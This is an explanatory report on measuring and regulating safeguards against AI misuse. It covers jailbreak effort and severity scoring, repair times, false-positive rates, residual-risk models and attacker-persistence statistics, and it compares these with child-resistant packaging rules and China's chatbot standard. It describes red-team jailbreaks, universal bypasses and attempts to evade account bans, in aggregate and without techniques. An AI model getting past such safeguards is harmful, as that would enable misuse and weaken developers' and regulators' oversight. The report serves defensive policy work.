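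Testers' knowledge of a system matters as much as their skill. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving government testers unprotected models, internal documents and live classifier scores. The testers found universal jailbreaks that worked against the company's classifiers. An outsider without that help would presumably take longer, so a report of how many hours a jailbreak took should also describe the tester's access.

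Money might be a better unit, since it can cover labour, computing and the price of a jailbreak that someone else has found. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that monitors black markets and buys any jailbreak cheap enough for an amateur attacker. A bounty is a poor guide to the price of a jailbreak because the developer chooses the amount. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report in its 2025 study, but a criminal might pay more.

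Finding a jailbreak can take far more effort than using it, however effort is measured. If an expert spends seven hours finding one and posts it online, the next attacker may need only minutes. Automation also reduces the human effort required, and government testers have already used it to turn a weaker jailbreak into an effective universal one.

### The severity of the worst jailbreak found

A count of jailbreaks treats a trivial one and a disastrous one alike. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it was developing with industry partners. The scale has four axes:

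- Capability gain is the uplift that the jailbreak gives an attacker.
- Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill in using AI models an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public one gets full marks, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero.

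An assessor adds the scores to assign the jailbreak one of five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak with zero capability gain is always CJS-0. Otherwise, an assessor can raise the calculated level, for example if no quick fix exists or if one output is dangerous enough by itself, but cannot lower it.

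As the Log4Shell example showed, a score can fall when other tools catch up. This makes sense for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but it makes the score less useful as a measure of danger. If a rival releases an equally skilled model with weak safeguards, a jailbreak of Fable 5 becomes less severe on the scale, even though attackers have more help than before.

Discoverability causes a similar difficulty for a regulator. A universal jailbreak reveals the same weakness whether its finder keeps quiet or posts it online, but posting it raises the score. A regulator judging a safeguard before release would probably do better to look at capability gain and breadth separately. The other axes are more useful for deciding how urgently to respond after release.

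The scale can also make a modest claim sound strong. Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1. Its example of a critical jailbreak was one that is universal, easy to find and easy to use on a model with high uplift. A universal jailbreak that only a specialist could find might be rated below critical. The severity of the worst jailbreak found is also limited by what the testers were able to do.

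People also disagree about what belongs on the scale. Soon after Fable 5's launch, Anthropic said one hacker's claimed jailbreak was not a real one, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. With Fable 5.1, the outside firm Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on tasks that required a working exploit for a known software flaw. It found no universal jailbreak but reported 11 candidate breaks. Anthropic reviewed them and decided that in all 11 the model had given only help that its policy allows. Seven produced no working exploit. The other four did, but a weaker model had supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have done about as well alone. That may be right, but Anthropic was judging its own product, and a stricter assessor could have recorded four partial failures.

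### Time to detect and repair a bypass

If every safeguard eventually fails, the length of each failure matters. A failure lasts from the first time someone gets past the safeguard until the developer closes the gap. A developer can date the first report it received but often can't date the first use by an attacker who kept quiet. The time from report to repair is easy to publish, but it leaves out the period before the report, which may be the most dangerous.

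The end of the interval is uncertain too. After a reported bypass of Fable 5 in June, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it said blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. That figure covers only the one technique, not close variants, and the new classifier also flagged more harmless coding requests than before. In the GPT-5.5 case, OpenAI updated its safeguards several times after the UK institute's jailbreak, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version. Ending the interval at OpenAI's last update would therefore count a repair that the institute had not confirmed.

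A speed target could also encourage shallow repairs. After government testers built a universal jailbreak against an early version of Anthropic's classifiers, the company restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of weakness instead of patching the one exploit. Such work is likely to take longer and protect more. A regulator could reasonably set a short deadline for limiting the damage and a longer one for a lasting fix, and require someone other than the developer to retest the safeguards before counting either step as complete.

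### False positives

Suppose a model receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. A classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. It blocks 99 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones, so about 99 of every 100 blocked requests are harmless. Most blocks are mistaken despite the low error rates because harmless requests far outnumber harmful ones.

If the false positive rate fell to 0.05%, the classifier would block about 500 harmless requests, and roughly one blocked request in six would be harmful. That false positive rate is near the share of all traffic that the final version in Cunningham and colleagues' study refused. Human review would also be more practical, since a reviewer would have about 600 cases to read instead of 10,000.

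Published rates are hard to compare because they come from different samples and count different things. Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from the 2025 study, a more than sevenfold difference. However, the 0.38% represents about 19 of 5,000 sampled conversations, while the 0.05% comes from a month of traffic to a newer model. In their own table, the older design refused 0.073%, which suggests an improvement of about a third. The two intermediate versions refused less than the final one. The figure of under 5% for Fable 5 counts sessions, each of which can contain many requests, and includes correct blocks.

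Some figures leave out the classifiers. Anthropic ran one test of sensitive but harmless requests without the additional safeguards it uses in production, and Fable 5.1 refused none of the requests when it had no system prompt (standing instructions from the developer). In a separate test on defensive coding work, Fable 5.1's classifiers blocked much less than Fable 5's but more than those of Claude Opus 5, another Anthropic model.

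An average refusal rate across all users also hides which users are most affected. Sharma and colleagues found that their chemical-weapons classifiers increased refusals more noticeably on chemistry questions than on general traffic. Even if the overall rate is tiny, a chemist could encounter the safeguard every day while most people never notice it. A regulator would learn more from separate rates for the professions most likely to ask legitimate questions close to prohibited topics.

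### From red-team results to residual risk

None of these measures estimates risk directly. Sharma and colleagues roughly linked them to risk by imagining a weapon that takes a series of steps to build, with a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, based on their best red teamer. If partial answers were worthless and the process had ten steps, an attacker would get everything they needed only about 0.6% of the time (0.6 to the tenth power). The researchers' own model gives partial answers some value, but it also assumes that the chance of success at each step is independent of the others. A universal jailbreak would break that assumption, because the same technique would work at almost every step.

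Clymer and colleagues, who include researchers from the UK institute, developed a fuller method, written as a safety case. The developer first sets a limit on the expected harm the model may add and chooses a particular route to that harm. Their example is a novice with less than $30,000. Experts write a set of requests that such a person would need answered, and a paid red team tries to get the model to answer them despite the safeguards. For each red teamer, the developer plots the hours spent against the number of requests fulfilled, with partial credit for partly useful answers.

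Constantly banning the red team's accounts would make the results erratic, so the developer lets the testers continue but adds time to their totals whenever they would have lost an account. A second red team determines how much time to add by trying to get around the identity checks on new accounts. The developer then combines the curves and extends them to estimate how long an attacker would need for any number of requests.

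The next stage turns time into expected harm. Experts estimate the number of attempts per year (*a*), the damage from a successful one (*D*), how likely an attacker is to spend a given time *t* on the attempt (*f*(*t*)) and the chance of success after that time (*p*(*t*)). The expected annual harm is:

*a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

The developer calculates the risk once for a world without the model and again for a world with the safeguarded model. The difference is the residual risk. Safeguards reduce it by delaying attackers, who still need the same answers but take longer to get them, and some of whom give up.

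In a hypothetical example, ten people a year attempt an attack, a successful attack causes $1 billion of damage, and anyone who gets 100 answers from the model has a 10% chance of succeeding. Getting those answers takes 20 days with an unprotected model, and 30% of attackers persist that long. The expected harm is 10 × 0.3 × 0.1 × $1 billion, or $300 million a year. If safeguards add 40 days and only 5% of attackers last the full 60, the expected harm falls to $50 million. If the expected harm without any model is $10 million, the safeguards cut the added risk from $290 million to $40 million a year. The developer may deploy if its limit on added risk is higher than $40 million.

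Testing continues after release, and the developer promises to correct the deployment within a month if the estimate is heading above the limit. To check whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly made the safeguards useless. With their example settings, risk took three months to cross the limit, longer than the month allowed for correction, because novices still needed time to complete their attempts. A month would be far too slow for harm that an attacker could cause in days, and Clymer and colleagues leave such threats as an open question.

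The method's accuracy depends on the experts' guesses. In the invented example, if 15% of attackers persisted for 60 days instead of 5%, the residual risk would rise from $40 million to $140 million even if the red-team results stayed the same. Clymer and colleagues call their model a toy with highly uncertain parameters, and they accept that some of its assumptions are false. They suggest choosing cautious values, though too much caution would produce false alarms and burden developers for no benefit. Even so, a regulator can challenge a stated guess about how long attackers persist more easily than an unsupported claim that safeguards are strong.

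A case built around novices also leaves out more capable attackers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 concluded that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups with chemical or biological weapons. Such groups could hire people as skilled as the red team and keep working much longer, so safeguard effectiveness against them would need a separate estimate.

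## How the pass mark is set and shown to be met

In Clymer and colleagues' example, the developer could deploy if its limit on added risk was above $40 million a year. Somebody has to choose the limit. A regulator could derive it from a level of harm that society tolerates, compare the model with what other models already allow, require the best current practice, or weigh benefits against costs. The same model can pass under one approach and fail under another. The developer then has to show that its safeguards meet the pass mark, which takes a lot of testing when failures are rare.

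### A tolerable level of harm

Regulators in several older industries start by limiting the likelihood and severity of harm. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call such a limit a risk threshold. In US aviation, failures that would prevent a plane from flying and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. The UK's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. An AI regulator might similarly limit how much a model could raise the chance of criminals causing a given amount of damage.

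Koessler and colleagues see several advantages in this approach. A regulator could use the same units for biological and cyber risks, so developers would be less likely to spend heavily on one and neglect the other. Because the limit would already exist, a company could not wait to see its results and then decide they were good enough. Developers would also be free to find cheaper or better safeguards.

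AI companies mostly set thresholds for capabilities instead. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, object that these thresholds mainly capture whether harm is possible and often neglect outside factors, such as who the attackers are. Companies can also be vague about how much risk they accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one company's framework 4% on setting a risk tolerance. The company had promised to bring risk to an "appropriate" or "acceptable" level without defining either word.

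It is hard to say what the pass mark should be based on. Most regulators seem to have copied their risk limits from other industries or countries, according to Koessler and colleagues, and many limit an individual's risk of death to one in a million per year. They agree much less about disasters. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the acceptable probability ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year, so an AI regulator could find a precedent for almost any limit.

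How much total risk a limit allows also depends on what it covers. US regulators used to limit the risk from each of the three main hazards of a rocket launch to 30 in a million, and later replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three. *CENTRY* (2026) proposes a similar "risk budget" for AI, with a limit for each component of a system. A conditional permission would also need a budget across models. If each model may add $50 million of expected harm a year, ten models could together add $500 million without any exceeding its limit.

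The main objection is that nobody can yet estimate the risk reliably. There have been few incidents to learn from, and the information is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which hold the intelligence on attackers. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses historical rates, incident reports and expert reviewers to estimate the risk without language models, then estimates how much the models add. This makes the estimates easier to inspect, though many are still guesses.

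A developer that needs a low risk estimate has an incentive to produce one. Koessler and colleagues suggest dividing a scenario into stages, such as acquiring a pathogen and releasing it, and asking different assessors about each. They conclude that for now risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them. The thresholds would mainly help regulators and companies decide which capabilities call for which safeguards.

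### What other models already allow

A regulator could instead ask how much risk a model adds beyond what other available AI models already pose. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks referred to this comparative standard, explicitly or implicitly. Anthropic and OpenAI, which gave the fullest reasons, argued that strict safeguards on their own models do less to reduce overall risk if a rival's model already offers the same dangerous capability with weaker safeguards.

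This standard becomes easier to meet whenever a rival developer is careless. In Clymer and colleagues' example, a rival releases an equally capable model with no safeguards, every attacker switches to it, and expected harm rises to about $300 million a year whatever the first developer does. The first developer's model would then add almost nothing to that total even without safeguards, so the developer could remove them and still pass, although the model is as dangerous as before.

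OpenAI's 2025 policy limited this effect. Before relaxing its requirements, OpenAI would have to confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. But a company could stay slightly ahead of its least careful competitor and still fall far below its original standard.

The standard can also loosen gradually. If each of 20 successive releases adds 5% to the total risk, the total grows to about 2.7 times its starting level, although each increase looks small. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that each model may appear safe while the cumulative risk becomes unacceptable. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) argues that comparisons with earlier AI can gradually make intolerable risks seem normal.

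Supporters of the comparative standard reply that blocking freely available capabilities prevents little harm. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that a model adds minimal risk if it only replicates capabilities that are already cheap and accessible. Blocking them also does some harm. Anthropic tries to stop Fable 5 from finding software flaws that other widely available models cannot find, but is more willing to let it look for flaws they can find. If attackers can already find a flaw with another tool, blocking Fable 5 mostly stops defenders from finding and fixing it.

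This reply is strong for something like a free software scanner but weaker for a rival's AI model. Williams and colleagues point out that attackers may not know about the rival's model, may find it harder to use, or may do more damage with two models than with one. The developer may also misjudge the rival's safeguards, since companies keep some of them secret. If the rival's model is hosted, the rival could withdraw it or repair its safeguards at any time.

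A regulator could reasonably count only alternatives that attackers can easily use and that nobody can withdraw. It could also ask for a second comparison with a fixed baseline, such as the technology of 2023, to show how much risk has grown in total. Anthropic has moved some way towards this. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company intends to be candid in its regular risk reports about models that pose a risk in absolute terms but add little to what rivals' models already allow.

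### The best current practice

A regulator can compare developers without lowering standards if it measures each one against the best. Some environmental and safety rules require the "best available technology". A European transport principle, known by its French initials GAMAB, requires that a new system introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

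A related British principle, dating from the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, requires operators to make risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). This typically means adding safety measures until the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Nuclear, aerospace and shipping regulators have all used the principle.

An advantage of this approach for AI safeguards is that the required standard rises as the technology improves. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, made classifiers far cheaper to run, so a developer that could plausibly have called such screening too expensive in 2025 would have had a much weaker excuse a year later. The regulator can also require a safeguard already known to be cheap and effective without first estimating the probability of a catastrophe.

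But the best current practice may not be good enough, since even the best-protected systems have had universal jailbreaks. Critics of ALARP also say it is vague and can encourage excessive caution and stifle innovation. A leading developer might hesitate to demonstrate an expensive new safeguard if the regulator would then require it.

Many industries therefore combine ALARP with limits on harm. Above an upper limit, the risk is unacceptable whatever it would cost to reduce. Between that limit and a lower one, the operator must apply ALARP, and below the lower limit it doesn't have to do anything more. This seems the most promising structure for AI as well, because a regulator can require good safeguards now and tighten the upper limit as risk estimates improve.

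### Benefits against costs

The July FRONTIER text weighs a model's benefits against its catastrophic risk. Koessler and colleagues think some form of cost-benefit analysis may be necessary, because the benefits AI could bring may not be comparable to those of any other industry. They found few regulators who had used it systematically to set a limit. Shipping regulators, an exception, calculated aviation's benefit per death, using company revenue to represent the benefit, and applied the same ratio to ships. Revenue would be a poor measure of AI's benefits, since it may leave out much of the value of a scientific advance.

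Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to safety-critical decisions under great uncertainty, partly because it is poor at accounting for harms that nobody can quantify. They mention robust decision making, a method from climate and disaster planning, as one alternative. Analysts test each option against many plausible futures instead of calculating a single best estimate. The method remains largely untested for frontier AI.

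Cost-benefit analysis is more useful for choosing between safeguards than for judging a whole model. Suppose an extra classifier would cut the residual risk from $40 million a year to $30 million but cost $50 million a year to run. It would fail a simple cost-benefit test. Under ALARP, the developer might still have to install it, depending on whether the regulator considered a cost of five times the benefit grossly disproportionate.

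A limit on harm gives a developer no reason to avoid blocking legitimate users. A regulator therefore probably needs a separate limit on false positives, whatever pass mark it chooses for attacks. Setting that limit means weighing the benefits lost when legitimate use is blocked against the risk added by loosening the safeguards.

### The arithmetic of a persistent attacker

A safeguard that blocks 99% of attacks sounds strong, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is:

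1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* at 1%, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The table shows how quickly the chance grows. Its last column gives the number of failure-free tests a developer would need to show the block rate with 95% confidence.

| Attempts blocked | Chance of a success in 10 tries | In 100 tries | In 1,000 tries | Failure-free tests needed |
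|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9.6% | 63% | More than 99.9% | About 300 |
| 99.9% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | About 3,000 |
| 99.99% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | About 30,000 |

If a regulator wants an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts to have less than a 5% chance of succeeding at least once, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, *p*, must be no higher than about 0.00005, or one in 20,000.

To show this, a developer has to run enough tests that a worse safeguard would probably have failed at least one. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of passing all *n* tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance at 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. A developer that runs 1,000 tests without a failure can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. To show that it meets the regulator's target, it would need about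 58,000 tests without a failure, or about 92,000 in total if one failed.

Even if all 5,681 jailbreak attempts in Sharma and colleagues' test had failed, an attacker who made 1,000 tries could still have had a 41% chance of succeeding at least once.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), from the US research organisation RAND, applies the same calculation to self-driving cars. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the US. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars were at least as safe, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would take about 12.5 years to do this. Google's cars drove about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015.

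Those 275 million miles would be enough only if the cars killed no one. If they killed people at the same rate as human drivers, estimating that rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet, and about 96 people would die during the testing. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not establish safety in terms of deaths and injuries before the cars went on sale. They also noted that the safer the cars became, the harder it would be to measure their safety.

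The number of tests required also depends on the chosen confidence level. Carmakers sometimes accept 50% for individual components, according to Kalra and Paddock. At that level, the AI developer would need only about 13,500 failure-free tests instead of 58,000, while 99% confidence would require about 90,000. A regulator that specified a block rate without a confidence level would leave much of the standard undecided.

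### Why the formula is only a guide

AI developers can test more easily than carmakers, because they can automate 58,000 tests and nobody dies when one fails. But people who attack AI models search for something like a method that always gets past the safeguards, whereas other drivers don't search for a manoeuvre that always makes a self-driving car crash. Attackers also learn from each refusal and change their approach, so their hundredth attempt may be much better than their first.

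Attackers' attempts are also not independent of one another. Imagine 100 attackers who make 100 attempts each, with an overall success rate of 1%. If every attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, about 63 of the attackers succeed at least once. If one attacker has a jailbreak that always works and the others never succeed, the overall rate is still 1%, but only one attacker succeeds. If that attacker then posts the jailbreak online, all 100 can succeed on their next attempt, and the measured rate of 1% is useless until the developer repairs the safeguard.

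A simple count of failures can be misleading. Cunningham and colleagues' red teamers found one high-risk jailbreak in 198,000 queries. If the queries were independent tests, that result would easily meet the target of one failure in 20,000. But the person who found the jailbreak could have used it repeatedly.

The formula can also overstate the danger, because a developer may catch the attacker before the hundredth try. If the developer bans an account after 20 blocked attempts, and the attacker cannot open another, the chance of getting past a classifier that blocks 99% of attempts falls from 63% to about 18%. Monitoring, combined with identity checks that make new accounts hard to get, can therefore compensate for a weaker classifier.

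### Forecasting failures that tests have not found

Researchers have looked for ways to learn about rare failures without testing at the scale of real use. A model can answer the same request differently each time, so a jailbreak that fails once may still have a small chance of working. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate that chance for each request, either by sampling many answers or by calculating how likely the model is to produce a particular harmful one. A simple count of successes would treat a failed attempt with a one in 100 chance of working the same as one with a one in a million chance, though the first is much more worrying.

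For a set of *n* requests with different chances of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

The riskiest requests often account for much of this total, and a larger set is likely to contain riskier ones. Jones and colleagues convert each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), and take the ten highest scores in a small sample. At the high end, the logarithm of the share of requests scoring at or above a given level falls roughly linearly as that level rises. They can extend this line to forecast how risky the riskiest request in a much larger set will be.

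The researchers tested this method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. In a broader set of tests on the most dangerous request, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. They also found that the total risk could be high even when no individual request was likely to succeed.

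This is impressive for such a small sample, but a factor of ten is a wide margin for a pass mark. If the estimate of *p* is 0.00005 and the true value could be ten times higher or lower, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has between about a 0.5% and a 40% chance of succeeding at least once. The study also assumed that attackers would not adapt and that requests after release would resemble those in the test. A developer could use the method to anticipate failures that ordinary testing would miss, but not to certify that a safeguard will resist a new kind of attack.

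Later work has not removed the difficulty. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes several new approaches to rare failures, including some that use a model's internal activity to guide the search. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods of training a system to generate realistic examples of a rare behaviour. No earlier training method beat the simple baseline of sampling from the model until the behaviour appears, then fine-tuning the model on those examples. Finding the examples takes more sampling as the behaviour becomes rarer.

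### What a regulator can ask for instead

Some regulators enforce a single percentage, for example for child-resistant packaging. For AI safeguards, a percentage is more useful for identifying failures than for justifying approval. If 10 of 300 varied attacks succeed, the safeguard almost certainly does not block 99% of such attacks, and the regulator can refuse permission without further testing. Most of the important questions would still be open if none of the 300 succeeded.

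As a condition of approving a model, a regulator could set a maximum chance that a given type of attacker succeeds over a whole campaign. The regulator would specify the attacker's skill, budget and time, perhaps a novice with $30,000 and three months. The developer would have to report how many tests it ran and how many failed, how long experts with a stated level of access took to find a universal jailbreak, and how reliably it detects and bans attackers. Separate limits would cover false positives and the time allowed for repairs.

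The developer should also have to explain how this evidence supports its estimate of harm. OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that companies should need structured safety documentation to continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards. A regulator could ask for the same documentation before deployment and test the developer's argument by changing its assumptions, such as how long attackers persist. If a model passes only on favourable assumptions, the regulator could limit its release to vetted users while the developer gathers better evidence.

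Koessler and colleagues suggest that crossing a risk threshold could trigger more detailed testing or a decision by the regulator, without automatically stopping the release. This suits uncertain evidence, though a regulator would still need the power to refuse permission. Estimates can also improve after release. Jones and colleagues propose tracking the most dangerous requests in real use to forecast how much longer a deployment can continue at low risk. A regulator could make permission depend on that forecast and require the developer to act before the first serious failure.

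## Two regimes with numerical pass marks: child-resistant packaging and China's AI standard

Two sets of rules state, as percentages, how well a safeguard must work. US regulations have done this for medicine packaging since the 1970s, and Chinese standards for chatbots since 2024. Both also limit how often the safeguard may block legitimate users, so a product cannot pass by blocking everyone.

### How a bottle cap passes

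Under the Poison Prevention Packaging Act of 1970, companies must use child-resistant packaging for about 30 categories of medicines and hazardous household products. Whether a product is covered depends on the substance and often the quantity. Acetaminophen (paracetamol), for instance, is covered when a package contains more than one gram. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which runs the scheme, cannot prescribe specific designs, so a manufacturer may use any cap or blister pack that meets the pass marks.

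The eCFR's *Poison Prevention Packaging*, the online text of the regulations, repeats the Act's definition: packaging that is "significantly difficult" for children under five to open within a reasonable time, and not difficult for normal adults to use properly. The definition expressly allows for some children opening the package.

At least 85% of the children in the test must fail to open the package in five minutes. The tester then opens an identical package in front of those still trying, without explaining how, and gives them another five minutes. At least 80% of all the children must have failed to open it by the end of the ten minutes. Blister packs and other single-dose packaging only have to meet the 80% requirement.

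The children are 42 to 51 months old and work in pairs, somewhere familiar such as their nursery school. They may bang the package, talk about it and watch each other. If they haven't tried their teeth by the halfway point, the tester tells them they can. Many real victims are younger. Worst Pills, Best Pills, a newsletter, describes a 2017 survey of people who called five US poison centres because a young child had got hold of pills. In 72% of cases, the child was two or under. The panel is probably better at opening bottles than the typical victim, although a child at home may have much longer than ten minutes.

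The test used 200 children until the CPSC changed the procedure in 1995 (Federal Register, 1995). A manufacturer now starts with 50 and adds 50 more at a time, up to a total of 200, only while the result is unclear. The package has to pass on both time limits.

| Children tested so far | Openings in first 5 minutes: pass | Fail | Openings in full 10 minutes: pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 or fewer | 11 or more | 5 or fewer | 15 or more |
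| 100 | 10 or fewer | 19 or more | 15 or fewer | 25 or more |
| 150 | 18 or fewer | 26 or more | 25 or fewer | 35 or more |
| 200 | 30 or fewer | 31 or more | 40 or fewer | 41 or more |

The early limits are strict. If 20% of all children could open a package within ten minutes, the chance that five or fewer of the first 50 would do so is just under 5%. After 200 children, the limit is 40 openings, or exactly 20%, with no allowance for sampling error. A package that passes with 40 openings could plausibly have a true opening rate between about 15% and 26%.

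For single-dose packaging, the tester records a failure only if a child gets into enough units to seriously harm a 25-pound child, or into more than eight, whichever number is lower. Opening one blister is therefore not necessarily a failure. Cunningham and colleagues' threshold for a high-risk jailbreak is similar.

### Keeping the cap usable

A package that nobody could open would pass the child test, so 100 adults aged 50 to 70 try it too. Each gets five minutes to open and close the package, then one minute to do the same with an identical one. At least 90% must succeed both times. The panel used to consist of younger adults, but the CPSC switched to older ones in 1995 to make closures easier for older people to open. The change probably protects children as well, since adults who struggle with a cap may leave it off.

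The 90% mark leaves out some of the people who struggle most. If an adult cannot open the package in the first five minutes, the tester hands over two ordinary bottles, and anyone who cannot open and close those is replaced on the panel. For elderly and disabled people, the Act lets a manufacturer sell one size in ordinary packaging, labelled for households without young children, as long as it also sells a child-resistant version. An AI developer that gives vetted biologists a model with fewer safeguards makes a similar exception.

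### Whether the caps saved lives

Deaths among children under five from the products now covered fell from 216 in 1972 to about 24 a year in 2016–2018, according to CPSC's *Pediatric Poisoning Fatalities*. The caps cannot account for the whole decline, because other kinds of accidental death among children also fell.

To isolate the effect of the packaging, Rodgers, an economist at the CPSC, compiled annual death rates from 1964 to 1992 in *The safety effects of child-resistant packaging for oral prescription drugs* (1996). Rodgers then used a regression to estimate how the rates after 1974 differed from what they would have been without the rule. The estimated reduction in deaths from prescription drugs was 45%, or about 460 children's lives saved, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Child-Resistant Packaging a Proven Lifesaver* (1996).

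CPSC's *Child Resistant Packaging Saves Lives* estimated that the packaging had saved about 700 lives since the early 1970s, counting prescription drugs and aspirin together. For aspirin alone, it cut the death rate by up to 0.88 per million children under five. The analysis accounted for the general decline in accidental child deaths, changes in how much of each product people used, and a fall in deaths from overdoses given as treatment.

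The best-known challenge came from the economist W. Kip Viscusi, who argued in *The Lulling Effect* (1984) that safety caps had made parents less careful. Some parents trusted the caps too much and left medicines within reach, while others left bottles open because the caps were a nuisance. Viscusi found no clear sign that the caps had reduced aspirin poisonings beyond the existing downward trend, and poisonings from some painkillers without safety caps had risen.

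Rodgers had data covering years after Viscusi's article. The estimate of 460 lives saved already accounts for any deaths caused by parents becoming more careless with prescription drugs because of the caps, since the death rates Rodgers used include those deaths. The estimate would miss any extra deaths from products outside the rule, so Viscusi's argument is harder to answer there. Regulators can partly fix this by covering more products, and acetaminophen is now covered. Overall, the evidence favours the caps, but the size of the benefit depends on a model of what would have happened without them, and parents could have become somewhat more careless even though the caps saved lives.

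Packaging can also pass the test without people using it properly. CPSC's *Child Resistant Containers Save Childrens Lives* describes a 1986 survey of 2,015 accidental ingestions of prescription drugs. Some pharmacists didn't know that they had to use child-resistant containers unless the customer asked for ordinary ones, and families mostly kept the medicine somewhere convenient, often on a kitchen counter or table. Packaging World's *CR packaging matters* reports that Rodgers also cautioned that child-resistant does not mean childproof and that safe storage matters most.

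### China's question banks

China's rules for generative AI services took effect in August 2023. The percentage pass marks came later, in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. Most of them moved to a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, in November 2025. That standard appears in English as the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025).

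Developers write their own test questions, subject to minimum numbers, and should update them at least monthly. They need three question banks:

| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that might produce unacceptable content | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
| Questions the model must refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
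| Questions the model must not refuse | 500 | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

An answer is acceptable if it contains none of 31 listed risks. At least 90% of answers must be acceptable when people check them, and again when software checks them using keywords or classifiers. The standard also sets marks for training data. For example, a developer must not use a source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or "unhealthy".

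The 90% mark applies to the model's raw output, so it is mainly a test of training. A filter that removed bad answers afterwards would not help a developer pass. To measure residual risk, a regulator would also need to test the complete service with its filters running.

The two documents give the marks different weight. TC260 listed all three as requirements in 2024. In the 2025 standard, only the 90% mark is in the main text. The 95% and 5% marks and the sizes of the banks are in an appendix of reference methods, although the main text still tells developers to refuse obviously extreme questions and answer all others. The 2024 document also told providers to take measures such as suspending service to a user who entered prohibited material three times in a row or five times in a day, while the 2025 standard lets providers choose how many violations trigger action.

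The questions that a model must not refuse cover sensitive subjects, including China's political system, ethnicity, history, "heroic martyrs", gender, age, occupation and health. A developer therefore cannot pass by making its chatbot avoid politics altogether. The 5% limit on refusals is not comparable with refusal rates for ordinary traffic, because most ordinary traffic is unrelated to forbidden subjects.

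### What 300 questions can establish

A model that refuses 285 of 300 questions scores exactly 95%. If the 300 are a random sample from a large bank, the result is consistent with a true refusal rate of roughly 92% to 97%. A model with a true rate of 93% would have about a one in ten chance of passing. If its developer could draw three samples and report the best, the chance would rise to more than one in four. A regulator could prevent this by drawing the sample itself.

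If the bank has only 500 questions, a sample of 300 covers more than half of it, so the score is a good guide to how the model handles the whole bank. It is a much weaker guide to how the model handles the questions the public will ask. Even a true rate of 95% is low for a dangerous capability, because attackers can keep trying.

A model can also reach the 90% mark while failing completely on one subject. The standard requires at least 50 questions on each of the political and discrimination risks, and at least 20 on each of the others. Suppose a developer has 2,000 questions, 50 of them on one risk. A random sample of 1,000 would include about 25 questions on that risk. The model could give unacceptable answers to all 25 and lose only 2.5 percentage points, so it could fail completely on about four such risks and still pass.

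### From the test to public release

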